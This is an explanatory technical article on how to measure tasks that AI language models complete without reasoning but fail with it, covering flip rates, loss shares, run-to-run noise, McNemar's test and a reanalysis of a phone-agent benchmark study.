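# Tasks an AI model completes without reasoning and fails with it: how such reversals are measured and what they show

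## Reasoning modes and the four possible outcomes of a paired test

Many AI language models can either answer directly or write out intermediate reasoning first. Reasoning has raised average scores in mathematics, programming and questions about images. But models fail some tasks with reasoning that they complete without it, and average scores don't show which ones. A paired test identifies these tasks by running each task both ways and comparing the two outcomes.

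Zhang, Gao and Xu (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agents?*, give an example from software that operates a phone through its screen. The instruction to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was to open a recipe app, search for "The Scotch Egg" and select it to view it. The screen it received already showed the recipe among the search results. Without reasoning, the model output a tap on the recipe and passed. With reasoning, it identified the same tap as the logical next action in its written notes, but then failed because it signaled that the task was complete without opening the recipe.

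### How reasoning is switched on and off

A reasoning mode is a setting in which a model writes intermediate reasoning before it answers or acts. That reasoning consists of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The terms "reasoning on" and "reasoning off" are used for at least four different interventions.

The crudest way to compare a model with and without reasoning is to swap in another model. Zhang and colleagues compared Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with a separate Gemini model, Flash Thinking. OLMo 3.1, a family of open models, also has separate Think and Instruct versions, each with its own weights (the numbers set by training). If the reasoning model fails a task that the other completes, the cause may be reasoning or any other difference in their training. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models judge sources, left OLMo out of its on/off comparison for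 this reason. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) found large harms from reasoning only between separately trained models, and in none of the 11 models that ran both modes on the same weights.

A second way, used by Alibaba's Qwen3 models, is a signal in the chat template, the fixed layout in which software wraps a conversation before the model receives it. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a training stage called Thinking Mode Fusion, in which the developers further trained a reasoning model on a mix of examples with and without reasoning. The examples without reasoning contain an empty reasoning block. To switch reasoning off, the software inserts an empty block at the start of the model's turn, and the model goes straight to the answer, as it learned to do in training. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how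 models interpret the words "some" and "or", used Qwen3 because the two templates differ only in that block.

This is about as clean as a switch gets, but Qwen3's off mode is a separately trained behaviour rather than the reasoning mode with the reasoning removed. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reports that only the flagship models went through the fusion stage, while the smaller ones learned both modes by imitating the flagships. A rougher method needs no such training. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) describes filling the reasoning block with one ready-made sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", then closing the block and letting the model answer.

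The third way is to set a token budget, which lets the model reason only up to a fixed number of tokens. In *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test of models on images and video, each model wrote one chain of reasoning of at most 2,048 tokens. The experimenters then cut that text at 0, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens, or left it at full length, added the marker that ends the reasoning, and read off the answer. They did not tell the model its budget, so a budget of 128 tokens produced the beginning of a longer argument, which may be quite different from a short argument.

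For the Qwen3.5 models, a reasoning budget of zero is the same as turning reasoning off, because the two prompts are identical. For Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma, the reasoning prompt has an extra line or flag, and these models scored 2.0 to 6.4 percentage points lower with a budget of zero than with reasoning off. Neither condition generated any reasoning, so the prompt alone caused the difference.

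The fourth way is to set an effort level, which controls how much the model reasons. OpenAI's developer guide lists values from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" up to "max", though not every model accepts every value. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) describes a similar control that Google introduced. An effort level doesn't set an exact amount of reasoning, since OpenAI's models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones at any given setting.

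According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for the Claude models, effort governs the whole response and not just the reasoning, so changing effort from low to high also affects the visible answer directly. The newer models reason adaptively, so they may write no reasoning for a simple request even with reasoning on. If an adaptive model fails a task with reasoning on but wrote no reasoning for it, the reasoning text cannot have caused the failure.

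Some models still reason at their lowest setting. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared models from five providers in two modes each, with the weights held fixed. The lowest level for Google's Gemini 3 Flash was "minimal", at which the model still reasons a little. The lowest for Gemini 3.1 Pro was "low".

Many of the newest models no longer have an off mode to test. As of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 reject any request to turn reasoning off, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects the effort level "none". A paired test of these models can only compare lower effort with higher effort. In models that still have an off mode, that mode can have its own faults. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 5 with reasoning disabled occasionally writes a tool command as plain text. Turning reasoning on might then turn a failure into a success by fixing the formatting,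 without improving the model's thinking.

A same-weights comparison runs one trained model in both modes, which removes differences in training. But an empty reasoning block, reasoning that is cut short and a lower effort level are different treatments, and there is no reason to expect them to cause reversals on the same tasks.

### Agents, benchmarks and what counts as a pass

An agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions in software over one or more steps. A harness consists of the model's instructions, its tools, and the code that controls how much of the history the model receives at each step. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A run is one attempt at every task under one fixed configuration, and each attempt either passes or fails.

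The scoring rule affects which tasks count as lost. The Scotch Egg case comes from AndroidControl, a static benchmark in which the model receives a recorded screen and the scorer compares its next action with the recorded one. A different action that would also have worked can count as a fail. AndroidWorld is interactive. The agent attempts 116 tasks in live apps, and code checks the app's internal state to see whether the task was done. Several routes can pass, but one odd action early in a task changes every later screen.

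A model can also fail a task because it reaches its output limit. Reasoning tokens and the answer share this limit, and OpenAI cautions that a response may reach it before any visible text appears. Some scorers count this as a failure. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, exclude truncated attempts from their data because the effect of a length limit would otherwise be mistaken for a change in ability.

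### The four cells and three measures

Once every task has a result in both modes, it falls into one of four cells.

| | Passed with reasoning on | Failed with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with reasoning off | passed in both | lost |
| Failed with reasoning off | gained | failed in both |

When a study compares effort levels, lower effort replaces "off" and higher effort replaces "on". Studies name the outcomes differently. The first version of the phone study, *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agent?* (Zhang, Gao and Xu, 2025), used T→F for a lost task and F→T for a gained one, and called the whole pattern "result inconsistency".

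Any task whose outcome differs between the two runs is a flip, whichever way it went. Three measures follow from the table:

- Flip rate = (lost + gained) / all tasks.
- Loss share = lost / (passed in both + lost). The denominator is everything the model passed with reasoning off, so this is the fraction of its successes that reasoning reversed.
- Net change = (gained − lost) / all tasks.

Net change equals the change in accuracy. Accuracy with reasoning off counts the tasks passed in both modes plus the lost ones, and accuracy with reasoning on counts the tasks passed in both modes plus the gained ones. Subtracting the first from the second cancels the tasks passed in both and leaves the number gained minus the number lost, either of which could be large.

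Take two invented models, each tested on 100 tasks.

| | Passed in both | Lost | Gained | Failed in both | Accuracy off | Accuracy on | Flip rate | Loss share | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 58 | 2 | 2 | 38 | 60% | 60% | 4% | 3.3% | 0 |
| Model B | 45 | 15 | 15 | 25 | 60% | 60% | 30% | 25% | 0 |

A leaderboard would show the same score for both models, with and without reasoning. Reasoning changes few of Model A's results. Model B, when it reasons, fails a quarter of the tasks it completes without reasoning, but it also completes an equal number of tasks that it fails without reasoning.

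Overall accuracy with reasoning off and on only bounds the share of tasks lost, meaning those the model completes with reasoning off and fails with it on. This share is at least p − q, or zero if q is larger, where p is accuracy with reasoning off and q is accuracy with it on. It cannot exceed either p or 1 − q, because every lost task is among both the tasks completed with reasoning off and the tasks failed with it on. If both accuracies are 60%, for example, the share lost could be anywhere from 0 to 40%, and narrowing that range requires the task-by-task results.

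Real results fall well inside the range. In one of the phone study's setups, the two Gemini models scored 46.0% and 45.6%, with 9.2% of tasks lost and 8.8% gained, which gives a flip rate of 18% and a loss share of 20%. Some of those flips would presumably have occurred between two runs with nothing changed.

### The negative flip rate and its three denominators

The four cells predate reasoning models and come from work on model updates, where a better model can make mistakes that the one it replaced did not. Software engineers call this a regression. Yan, Xiong and colleagues studied regressions in image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) and called the lost cases negative flips. Their negative flip rate is the share of all cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. They found that a large gain in accuracy does not bring this rate to zero. Replacing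 AlexNet, an early image network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 still produced a rate of 3%.

*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (Cai, Mansimov and colleagues, 2022) notes that a one-point improvement may consist of 6% of cases repaired and 5% newly broken. It also points out that the negative flip rate, which divides the newly broken cases (negative flips) by all cases, can never exceed the new model's error rate. This makes it hard to compare an accurate model with a poor one. The paper therefore proposes the negative flip impact, which divides the negative flips by the new model's errors. In one update of a program that parses spoken commands, accuracy rose by 1.3 points and the negative flip rate was only 3.32%. The negative flip impact was about 25%, meaning that about a quarter of the new model's errors were on commands the old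 model had parsed correctly.

Sheng and Lu also use the name "negative flip rate", but they divide by the number of cases the old model got right. They want to predict which correct answers an update will spoil, so they exclude cases the old model already got wrong. If we treat reasoning off as the old model and reasoning on as the new one, their rate is the loss share.

Model B's 15 lost tasks therefore yield three figures.

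| Divide the lost tasks by | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| all tasks | 15 / 100 | 15% |
| tasks passed with reasoning off | 15 / 60 | 25% |
| tasks failed with reasoning on | 15 / 40 | 37.5% |

Two papers could report 15% and 25% for the same data, both under the heading "negative flip rate", and both be right.

The choice of denominator matters most when the two modes are far apart in accuracy. Suppose Model B had gained 35 tasks instead of 15, with the same 15 lost. The first two figures would stay the same, but the third would double to 75% because the errors in the denominator would fall to 20. Reasoning would look more harmful even though it had helped more. Dividing by all tasks misleads when the model passes few tasks without reasoning. If a model passes 10 of 100 tasks without reasoning and fails 5 of those with it, the rate is 5% by the original definition, even though the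 model has lost half of what it could do. For someone with a working agent who is thinking of switching reasoning on, the loss share is the most direct of the three measures.

Yan and colleagues offer another version, which divides the actual rate of negative flips by the rate expected if the two models' successes were independent. The expected rate is the old model's accuracy times the new model's error rate. For Model B that is 0.60 × 0.40, or 24 lost tasks in 100, and its actual 15 are 62.5% of this. When Yan and colleagues trained one small image network twice on the same data, the ratio was about 30%.

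That last pair involved no improvement but still had negative flips in 6.4% of cases. Two copies of ResNet-152 that differed only in their random starting values reached the same accuracy, 78.3%, but disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. Cai and colleagues found that retraining a sentence parser with a new random seed changed its parses of 3.67% of sentences from right to wrong. Since tasks can flip without any meaningful change to the model, a raw count of lost tasks cannot be attributed to reasoning without knowing how many would have flipped anyway.

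## How many flips chance alone produces

A language model usually picks each token by a weighted random draw, so two attempts at the same task can diverge within a few words and end differently, even with the same weights, prompt and reasoning setting. For many tasks, it therefore makes more sense to ask how likely a model is to pass than whether it can. A paired test that runs each task once in each mode compares two random outcomes, and some of the tasks that pass without reasoning and fail with it do so by chance.

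### A pass probability for each task

Let p be the probability that a model passes a given task with reasoning off, and q the probability that it passes with reasoning on. Assume that the runs are independent, so that luck in one has no effect on the other. The probabilities then multiply, so the chance of a loss is p(1 − q) and the chance of a gain is q(1 − p). Adding up over all tasks gives:

- expected lost tasks = sum of p(1 − q)
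- expected gained tasks = sum of q(1 − p)

Gains minus losses equal the sum of q − p, because the pq terms cancel. Chance therefore inflates gains and losses by the same amount, so it doesn't bias the net change.

Suppose reasoning has no effect, so that p = q on every task. The probability of a loss is then p(1 − p), which is zero only if the model always passes the task or always fails it. A task with p = 0.5 is lost in a quarter of paired tests and gained in another quarter. With 100 tasks at p = 0.9, a paired test has an average of nine lost tasks and nine gained ones. Someone reading the nine failed attempts could probably find a faulty step in each and blame the reasoning for the loss.

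Now suppose reasoning does some harm. The true loss on a task is the drop in its pass probability, p − q, or zero if there is no drop, which we can write as max(p − q, 0). Take a task that falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The true loss is 0.2, but one run per mode records a loss with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The general relation is

p(1 − q) = (p − q) + q(1 − p).

When reasoning lowers the success rate on a task, the expected count of losses, p(1 − q), exceeds the true loss, p − q, by q(1 − p), which is the probability that the same task would show up as gained. When reasoning raises the success rate or leaves it unchanged, the true loss is zero and the whole expected count is overstatement. The expected count equals the true loss only if the outcome is certain in at least one mode. A single pair of runs can still undercount the losses by chance, but on average it overcounts them.

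### Two models that a single paired test cannot separate

Two hypothetical models are each tested on 100 tasks, with and without reasoning. In both modes, the unsteady model always passes 30 tasks, always fails another 30, and passes each of the remaining 40 half the time. The steady model gets the same result every time it attempts a task in the same mode. It passes 40 tasks in both modes, fails 40 in both, passes 10 only without reasoning, and passes 10 only with it.

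| | Unsteady model (averages) | Steady model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in each mode | 50% | 50% |
| Lost tasks | 10 | 10 |
| Gained tasks | 10 | 10 |
| Flips between two runs with reasoning off | 20 | 0 |
| Flips between two runs with reasoning on | 20 | 0 |

Each of the unsteady model's 40 uncertain tasks has a 0.5 × 0.5 chance of being lost, so 10 are lost on average, and usually between about 7 and 13 in any one test. Reasoning has no effect on this model, but it has permanently reversed a fifth of the steady model's successes. One run per mode can provide only the first three rows, which are the same for both models, so reruns are needed to tell them apart.

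In medicine too, a patient who does better on one drug than on another may respond to it better, or may just have had a good month. *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study* describes a trial that gave each patient four blood pressure drugs, one at a time, and then repeated two of them. Without the repeats, according to the paper, the trial could not distinguish real differences in a patient's response to the drugs from seasonal or day-to-day variation. According to *Response heterogeneity*, a paper on personalised medicine, such trials are rare because they are long and expensive, and because they assume that one treatment wears off before the next begins. Repeating a test is much easier with a model, since each attempt can start from a clean state.

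### The excess flip rate

The excess flip rate is the flip rate between the two modes minus the average flip rate between reruns within each mode. For a single task with independent runs, the parts are:

- flip between the modes: p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq
- flip between two runs with reasoning off: 2p(1 − p)
- flip between two runs with reasoning on: 2q(1 − q)
- average of the two rerun rates: p + q − p² − q²

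Subtracting the last line from the first leaves p² − 2pq + q², or (p − q)². The expected excess flip rate over a whole benchmark is the mean of (p − q)² across its tasks. Because squares are never negative, gains on some tasks cannot cancel losses on others, so the mean is zero only if reasoning leaves every task's pass probability unchanged. The expected excess is 0 for the unsteady model and 20% for the steady one.

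*Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning and Li, 2026) applies the same subtraction to a system that answers questions using retrieved documents. Ning and Li kept the model fixed and expanded the document collection from one part to seven. They asked each of 400 questions twice with each collection. Answers from different collections disagreed in meaning 21.1% of the time, while answers from the same collection disagreed 10.9% of the time, an excess of 10.25 percentage points. Comparing exact wording instead gave disagreement rates of 81.2% and 74.8%, so someone who compared the wording of just one answer per collection would wrongly attribute changes in four out of five answers to the update.

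Accuracy in that experiment fell by only 1.5 points, because 46 of 800 comparisons went from matching the reference answer to not matching it and 34 went the other way. Nearly all of the excess came from 40 questions that the system answered one way both times before the expansion and another way both times after it. So this system was rather like the steady model with some noise added.

The method needs at least two runs in each mode. With so few runs, the estimate can fall below zero by chance, and Ning and Li keep the negative values because dropping them would raise the average. The runs should also alternate between modes. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), a study of how to choose between models, estimated its noise from two runs and notes that a temporary server problem during one of them would look just like a higher flip probability.

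The excess flip rate is hard to interpret because it squares the change in each task's pass probability. It is 9% if all 100 tasks fall from 0.9 to 0.6, and also if nine tasks fall from 1 to 0 and the rest don't change. The net change is −30 points in the first case and −9 in the second, so it's worth reporting both measures. The excess flip rate also combines gains and losses. For the loss share, the natural baseline is the fraction of tasks passed in one run with reasoning off that fail in another such run. That fraction is about 20% for the unsteady model, the same as its loss share between modes, and zero for the steady model.

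### McNemar's exact test

Studies with one run per mode often rely on McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, describe the exact version, which works as follows for lost and gained tasks:

1. Set aside every task with the same outcome in both modes.
2. Count the lost tasks and the gained tasks, and add them to get the number of flips.
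3. Assume that each flip was equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a fair coin.
4. Calculate the probability that this many tosses would give the smaller of the two counts, or fewer.
5. Double it, to allow for an imbalance in either direction. If losses equal gains, the result is 1.

The result is the p-value, a separate quantity from the pass probability p. By convention, researchers treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference.

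*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which a repair method fixes 8 of 20 cases and breaks 1. The other 11 cases don't change, so the calculation uses only the nine flips. If each flip were equally likely to be a fix or a break, there would be 512 equally likely sequences, of which one has no breaks and nine have exactly one. The probability of at most one break is therefore 10/512, or about 0.02. Doubling it to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives 0.039.

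If reasoning had no effect on any task, losses and gains would be equally likely, so a strong imbalance is good evidence that it has some effect. But a balance isn't evidence that it has none, because the test only checks whether overall accuracy differs, and real gains can offset real losses. The steady model has 10 losses and 10 gains, all of them real, and its p-value is 1. The p-value would still be 1 on a benchmark a thousand times larger, with 10,000 real losses and 10,000 real gains.

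A p-value of 1 can just as easily come from noise alone. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a retest with nothing changed. In one group of 18 flawed items, Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 on the first run and 8 on the second. Seven verdicts flipped between runs, four away from rejection and three toward it, giving a p-value of 1. The model rejected none of the 18 sound versions of those items in either run, so none of those verdicts flipped.

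A statistically significant change in accuracy doesn't show which individual losses were caused by reasoning. If a model gains 40 tasks with reasoning and loses 10, reasoning has clearly raised its accuracy, but chance could account for all, some or none of the 10 losses.

The exact test is also conservative. Fagerland and colleagues calculated its false alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios with no true difference, and at a nominal 5% level the rate never went above 3.7%. They prefer the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the exact observed split from the p-value. Its false alarm rate also stayed below 5% in every scenario. The choice of test only matters near the threshold. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found one pair of models on a public leaderboard whose gap was significant by the usual large-sample approximation (p = 0.049) but not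 by the exact test (p = 0.054).

Extra runs can't simply count as extra pairs in the same test, because repeated attempts at one task are not independent. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its analysis, which draws 500 pairs from 100 tasks, so it also reports how many tasks gained and how many lost.

### Counting a task as solved if any attempt passes

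Another common way to handle noise is to give the model k attempts at each task and count the task as solved if any attempt passes. The resulting score is called pass@k. A lost task is then one that the model passes at least once in k attempts with reasoning off but never in k attempts with reasoning on. This seems like strong evidence, since the model had several chances to succeed with reasoning on.

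But suppose p is the same in both modes. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance of a false loss is the product:

(1 − (1 − p)^k)(1 − p)^k

The two factors add to 1, so their product peaks at one quarter, when both are one half. For k = 4, this happens at p ≈ 0.16. A task the model passes about one time in six, with or without reasoning, is counted as lost in a quarter of such comparisons.

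| Pass probability in both modes | False loss, 1 attempt | False loss, any of 4 | False loss, any of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 15.1% | 22.3% |
| 0.16 | 13.4% | 25.0% | 18.6% |
| 0.50 | 25.0% | 5.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.80 | 16.0% | 0.2% | below 0.1% |

The rule reduces false losses on tasks the model usually passes but increases them on tasks it seldom passes. The unsteady model's 40 uncertain tasks would produce only 2.3 false losses on average under any-of-4, down from 10. But if those tasks had a pass probability of 0.16, the rule would nearly double the false losses, from 5.4 to 10. More attempts only move the peak in false losses toward harder tasks, to p ≈ 0.08 for k = 8. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) makes the related objection that the score mixes ability with luck, because with enough attempts a model solves any task it has some chance of passing.

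The opposite rule counts a task as solved only if all k attempts pass. Its false losses also peak at 25%, but at p ≈ 0.84 for k = 4. The two rules can give very different scores. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, one configuration of Claude Opus made eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. It failed every attempt on 8 tasks, passed every attempt on 6, and passed some attempts on the other 11. It therefore solved 68% of the tasks under any-of-8 and 24% under all-of-8.

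A more reliable rule is to count a task as lost only if every attempt passes with reasoning off and every attempt fails with it on. If the pass probability p is the same in both modes, a task meets this rule by chance with probability (p(1 − p))^k for k attempts per mode, which is at most 6.3% for two attempts and 0.4% for four. However, the rule misses partial losses. A task whose pass probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6 with reasoning on would meet the four-attempt rule less than 2% of the time.

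### How large the noise is in practice

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance in the difference between two models' scores into prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Wang measured both for more than 100,000 pairs of models.

For pass/fail scores, the paired prediction variance is the mean of p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), which is the average rerun flip rate defined above. The paired data variance is the excess flip rate minus the square of the net change.

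Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise. So when two models of similar accuracy each take a benchmark once, typically at least half of the flips are of the kind that reruns alone would produce. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. Variance is the square of standard error, so more than 80% of the flips there would typically be of this kind. For two training runs that started from the same model, tested on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the ratio of standard errors was about one to six, which puts the share at about 97%. None of these comparisons was between reasoning modes. Switching reasoning on probably changes a model's behaviour more than a little extra training does, so the share due to chance may well be lower.

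Wang also gives a formula that fits many benchmarks. It assumes that a model passes most tasks either nearly always or nearly never, with the mix set by its overall accuracy a. The expected flip rate on a rerun is then a(1 − a). Half of those flips are losses, so the loss share, which is losses divided by tasks first passed, is (1 − a)/2, or half the error rate. By this estimate, a model with 60% accuracy would fail 20% of the tasks it had passed on an unchanged rerun.

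The phone study's two Gemini models, at about 46% accuracy, had a flip rate of 18% and a loss share of 20%. The formula predicts 25% and 27% from reruns alone, so the raw counts by themselves are no evidence that reasoning reversed anything. Some of the flips may still have been real effects of reasoning, because the formula is a rule of thumb and the phone study may have had less random variation than most.

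Measured flip rates vary too much for any formula to replace reruns. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, 5.4% of 4,116 outcomes flipped between two runs, but the rate was zero for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 10.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had models judge pairs of answers ten times and found that two runs disagreed on about 5% of verdicts. The verdict changed at least once in 12–14% of comparisons, and within that group two runs disagreed 39% of the time. This is close to the unsteady model's pattern, in which most tasks have the same outcome every time and a minority have close to even odds of success or failure.

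Some kinds of failure are also more likely to recur than others. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse data, ran each task three times. Of the data-science errors that occurred at least once, 52% occurred in all three runs, compared with 36% of reasoning errors and 8% of failures of tools or the software environment. A failure caused by a crashed tool is therefore weak evidence of a real reversal.

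### Why deterministic decoding does not solve the problem

A model's temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses tokens. At temperature zero it always takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. In principle each task then has one outcome per mode, so p and q are each 0 or 1 and no flip is due to chance. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites greedy decoding as the reason McNemar's exact test suits its single runs.

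Greedy output can still vary. Computers round off as they add, so the order of addition can change the last digits of a sum. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this order depends on how many requests the server is processing together. When two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding, alone and in batches of several sizes. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the output diverged from the solo run at the 58th token, while the larger batches matched the solo run. The judges in *Pinned and Still Unstable* also ran at temperature zero. Long reasoning has more near-ties than a short answer, so it probably diverges more often.

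*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested greedy decoding on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. The variation in output across them almost disappeared when the computation used 32-bit numbers instead of a common 16-bit format.

A perfectly repeatable result can still depend on something trivial. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) made harmless edits to science questions, such as doubling a space or adding a typo, and, without random sampling, recorded the answer each model ranked highest. Some correct answers became wrong. Swapping easily confused words changed around fifty of each model's answers but left its average accuracy almost unchanged.

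Small edits also disturb written reasoning. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026), suppressing one unimportant word in arithmetic problems changed 23% of Qwen-3.5-4B's final answers, with 13.5% going from wrong to right and 4.6% from right to wrong. These figures cover only problems where the method found such a word. Small edits can change average accuracy too. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) varied one delimiter character in the prompt, and in the most extreme of several cases accuracy ranged from 35% to 75%.

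So greedy decoding doesn't remove the arbitrariness. It gives each uncertain task a fixed result, but a different, equivalent prompt might have produced the opposite one. Wang has direct evidence of this from CRUXEval, a test of code understanding. At a temperature of 0.8, most of the noise between models was prediction noise, which varies randomly from run to run. At 0.2, the total noise was the same, but most of it was data noise, which is repeatable.

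Switching reasoning modes often changes the prompt, and in the S1Arena-MM test that prompt change alone lowered some models' scores. Under greedy decoding, a model that failed a task because of the changed prompt would fail it on every rerun, and the failure would look like an effect of reasoning.

A placebo edit, which changes the wording of a question but not its meaning, can show how many flips to expect from rewording alone. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions where it should not have affected the diagnosis, and an 8-billion-parameter model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they instead reworded one sentence without changing its meaning, altering about as many tokens, the model changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% is not clear evidence of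 gender bias. A 70-billion-parameter model changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the rewording, a difference that was significant but much smaller than the raw 7.4%.

A study of reasoning modes can do the same by running each task in both modes with several harmless rewordings of the prompt. If p and q are the shares of possible rewordings on which the model passes the task in each mode, the formulas above apply unchanged, even with deterministic decoding. A second rewording in the same mode then serves as the rerun.

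## Single-run comparisons on phone-operating agents

Zhang and colleagues released the first version of their phone study in March 2025. They expected reasoning to help on phones, where an agent meets unfamiliar screens and has to correct its own mistakes. But reasoning changed the average score by less than five points in 14 of their 20 comparisons, and lowered it by 16 points or more in three. Agents failed on substantially different tasks with reasoning than without it, which Zhang and colleagues called "result inconsistency". They concluded that reasoning's benefits and harms roughly cancelled out.

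### Models, benchmarks and agent designs

The study compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode off and with it on, using a budget of 1,024 reasoning tokens, so both sets of results come from the same weights. It also compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with the experimental Flash Thinking, which is a separate model.

ScreenSpot tests grounding, the ability to find the place on a screen that an instruction refers to. The model receives a screenshot and an instruction and replies with coordinates. Zhang and colleagues used the mobile part of the benchmark and asked for the answer in three formats: a box around the target in normalized coordinates (relative to screen size), a box in pixels, and a normalized center point.

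The comparison on AndroidControl, the static benchmark of recorded screens, used 500 randomly drawn tasks. The model also received a list of the screen's elements with their positions, so it didn't have to estimate coordinates from the image. The four agent designs differed in what else the prompt contained: the overall task, an instruction for the current step, both, or the overall task plus the actions taken so far.

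AndroidWorld tested three agent designs on 116 tasks in live apps. Two were versions of M3A, an agent that sees screenshots. In one version, numbered marks label the elements on the screen (set-of-mark, or SoM), and in the other, the agent gets the accessibility tree, a text description of the elements. The third design, T3A, uses only the tree.

### The results as counts

The paper gives each cell as a percentage of all tasks. The counts below are those percentages converted back into whole numbers, and the loss shares and p-values are calculated from the counts. The paper doesn't include any of these figures or the number of ScreenSpot tasks, but a total of 502 makes every ScreenSpot percentage a whole number of tasks, allowing for rounding. One Gemini row on AndroidControl fits a total of 499 tasks, and the Gemini rows on AndroidWorld fit 114 or 115, so a few attempts seem to be missing.

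Gemini 2.0 Flash (off) against Flash Thinking (on):

| Setup | Passed in both | Lost | Gained | Failed in both | Loss share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot, normalized box | 71 | 181 | 37 | 213 | 71.8% | below 0.001 |
| ScreenSpot, pixel box | 17 | 58 | 51 | 376 | 77.3% | 0.57 |
| ScreenSpot, center point | 89 | 177 | 28 | 208 | 66.5% | below 0.001 |
| AndroidControl, task | 162 | 42 | 51 | 244 | 20.6% | 0.41 |
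| AndroidControl, step | 299 | 25 | 29 | 147 | 7.7% | 0.68 |
| AndroidControl, task and step | 280 | 34 | 38 | 148 | 10.8% | 0.72 |
| AndroidControl, task and past actions | 184 | 46 | 44 | 226 | 20.0% | 0.92 |
| AndroidWorld, M3A with SoM | 26 | 14 | 12 | 63 | 35.0% | 0.85 |
| AndroidWorld, M3A with tree | 18 | 12 | 7 | 78 | 40.0% | 0.36 |
| AndroidWorld, T3A with tree | 31 | 14 | 11 | 58 | 31.1% | 0.69 |

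Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off against reasoning on:

| Setup | Passed in both | Lost | Gained | Failed in both | Loss share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot, normalized box | 48 | 90 | 9 | 355 | 65.2% | below 0.001 |
| ScreenSpot, pixel box | 12 | 2 | 2 | 486 | 14.3% | 1 |
| ScreenSpot, center point | 27 | 5 | 48 | 422 | 15.6% | below 0.001 |
| AndroidControl, task | 195 | 17 | 23 | 265 | 8.0% | 0.43 |
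| AndroidControl, step | 292 | 5 | 27 | 176 | 1.7% | below 0.001 |
| AndroidControl, task and step | 275 | 16 | 29 | 180 | 5.5% | 0.07 |
| AndroidControl, task and past actions | 186 | 29 | 34 | 251 | 13.5% | 0.61 |
| AndroidWorld, M3A with SoM | 63 | 1 | 12 | 40 | 1.6% | 0.003 |
| AndroidWorld, M3A with tree | 45 | 7 | 13 | 51 | 13.5% | 0.26 |
| AndroidWorld, T3A with tree | 57 | 6 | 11 | 42 | 9.5% | 0.33 |

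The paper's largest figure is 36%, the share of all ScreenSpot tasks that Gemini completed and Gemini Thinking failed. Those 181 tasks are 72% of the 252 that Gemini completed.

### What the counts permit

On AndroidWorld with the SoM design, the Gemini pair lost 14 of 40 successes, a loss share of 35%, and gained 12 tasks. A 14-to-12 split would be unremarkable in 26 coin tosses (p ≈ 0.85). For a model with 35% accuracy, Wang's rule of thumb for reruns predicts a flip rate of 23% and a loss share of 33% with nothing changed. The observed flip rate was also 23%, and the other two designs match their predictions nearly as closely. The two separately trained models therefore differed about as much as the rule predicts for two runs of the same model. Some of the flips may still have been real, but there is no basis in these data for attributing any particular one of the 14 losses to reasoning.

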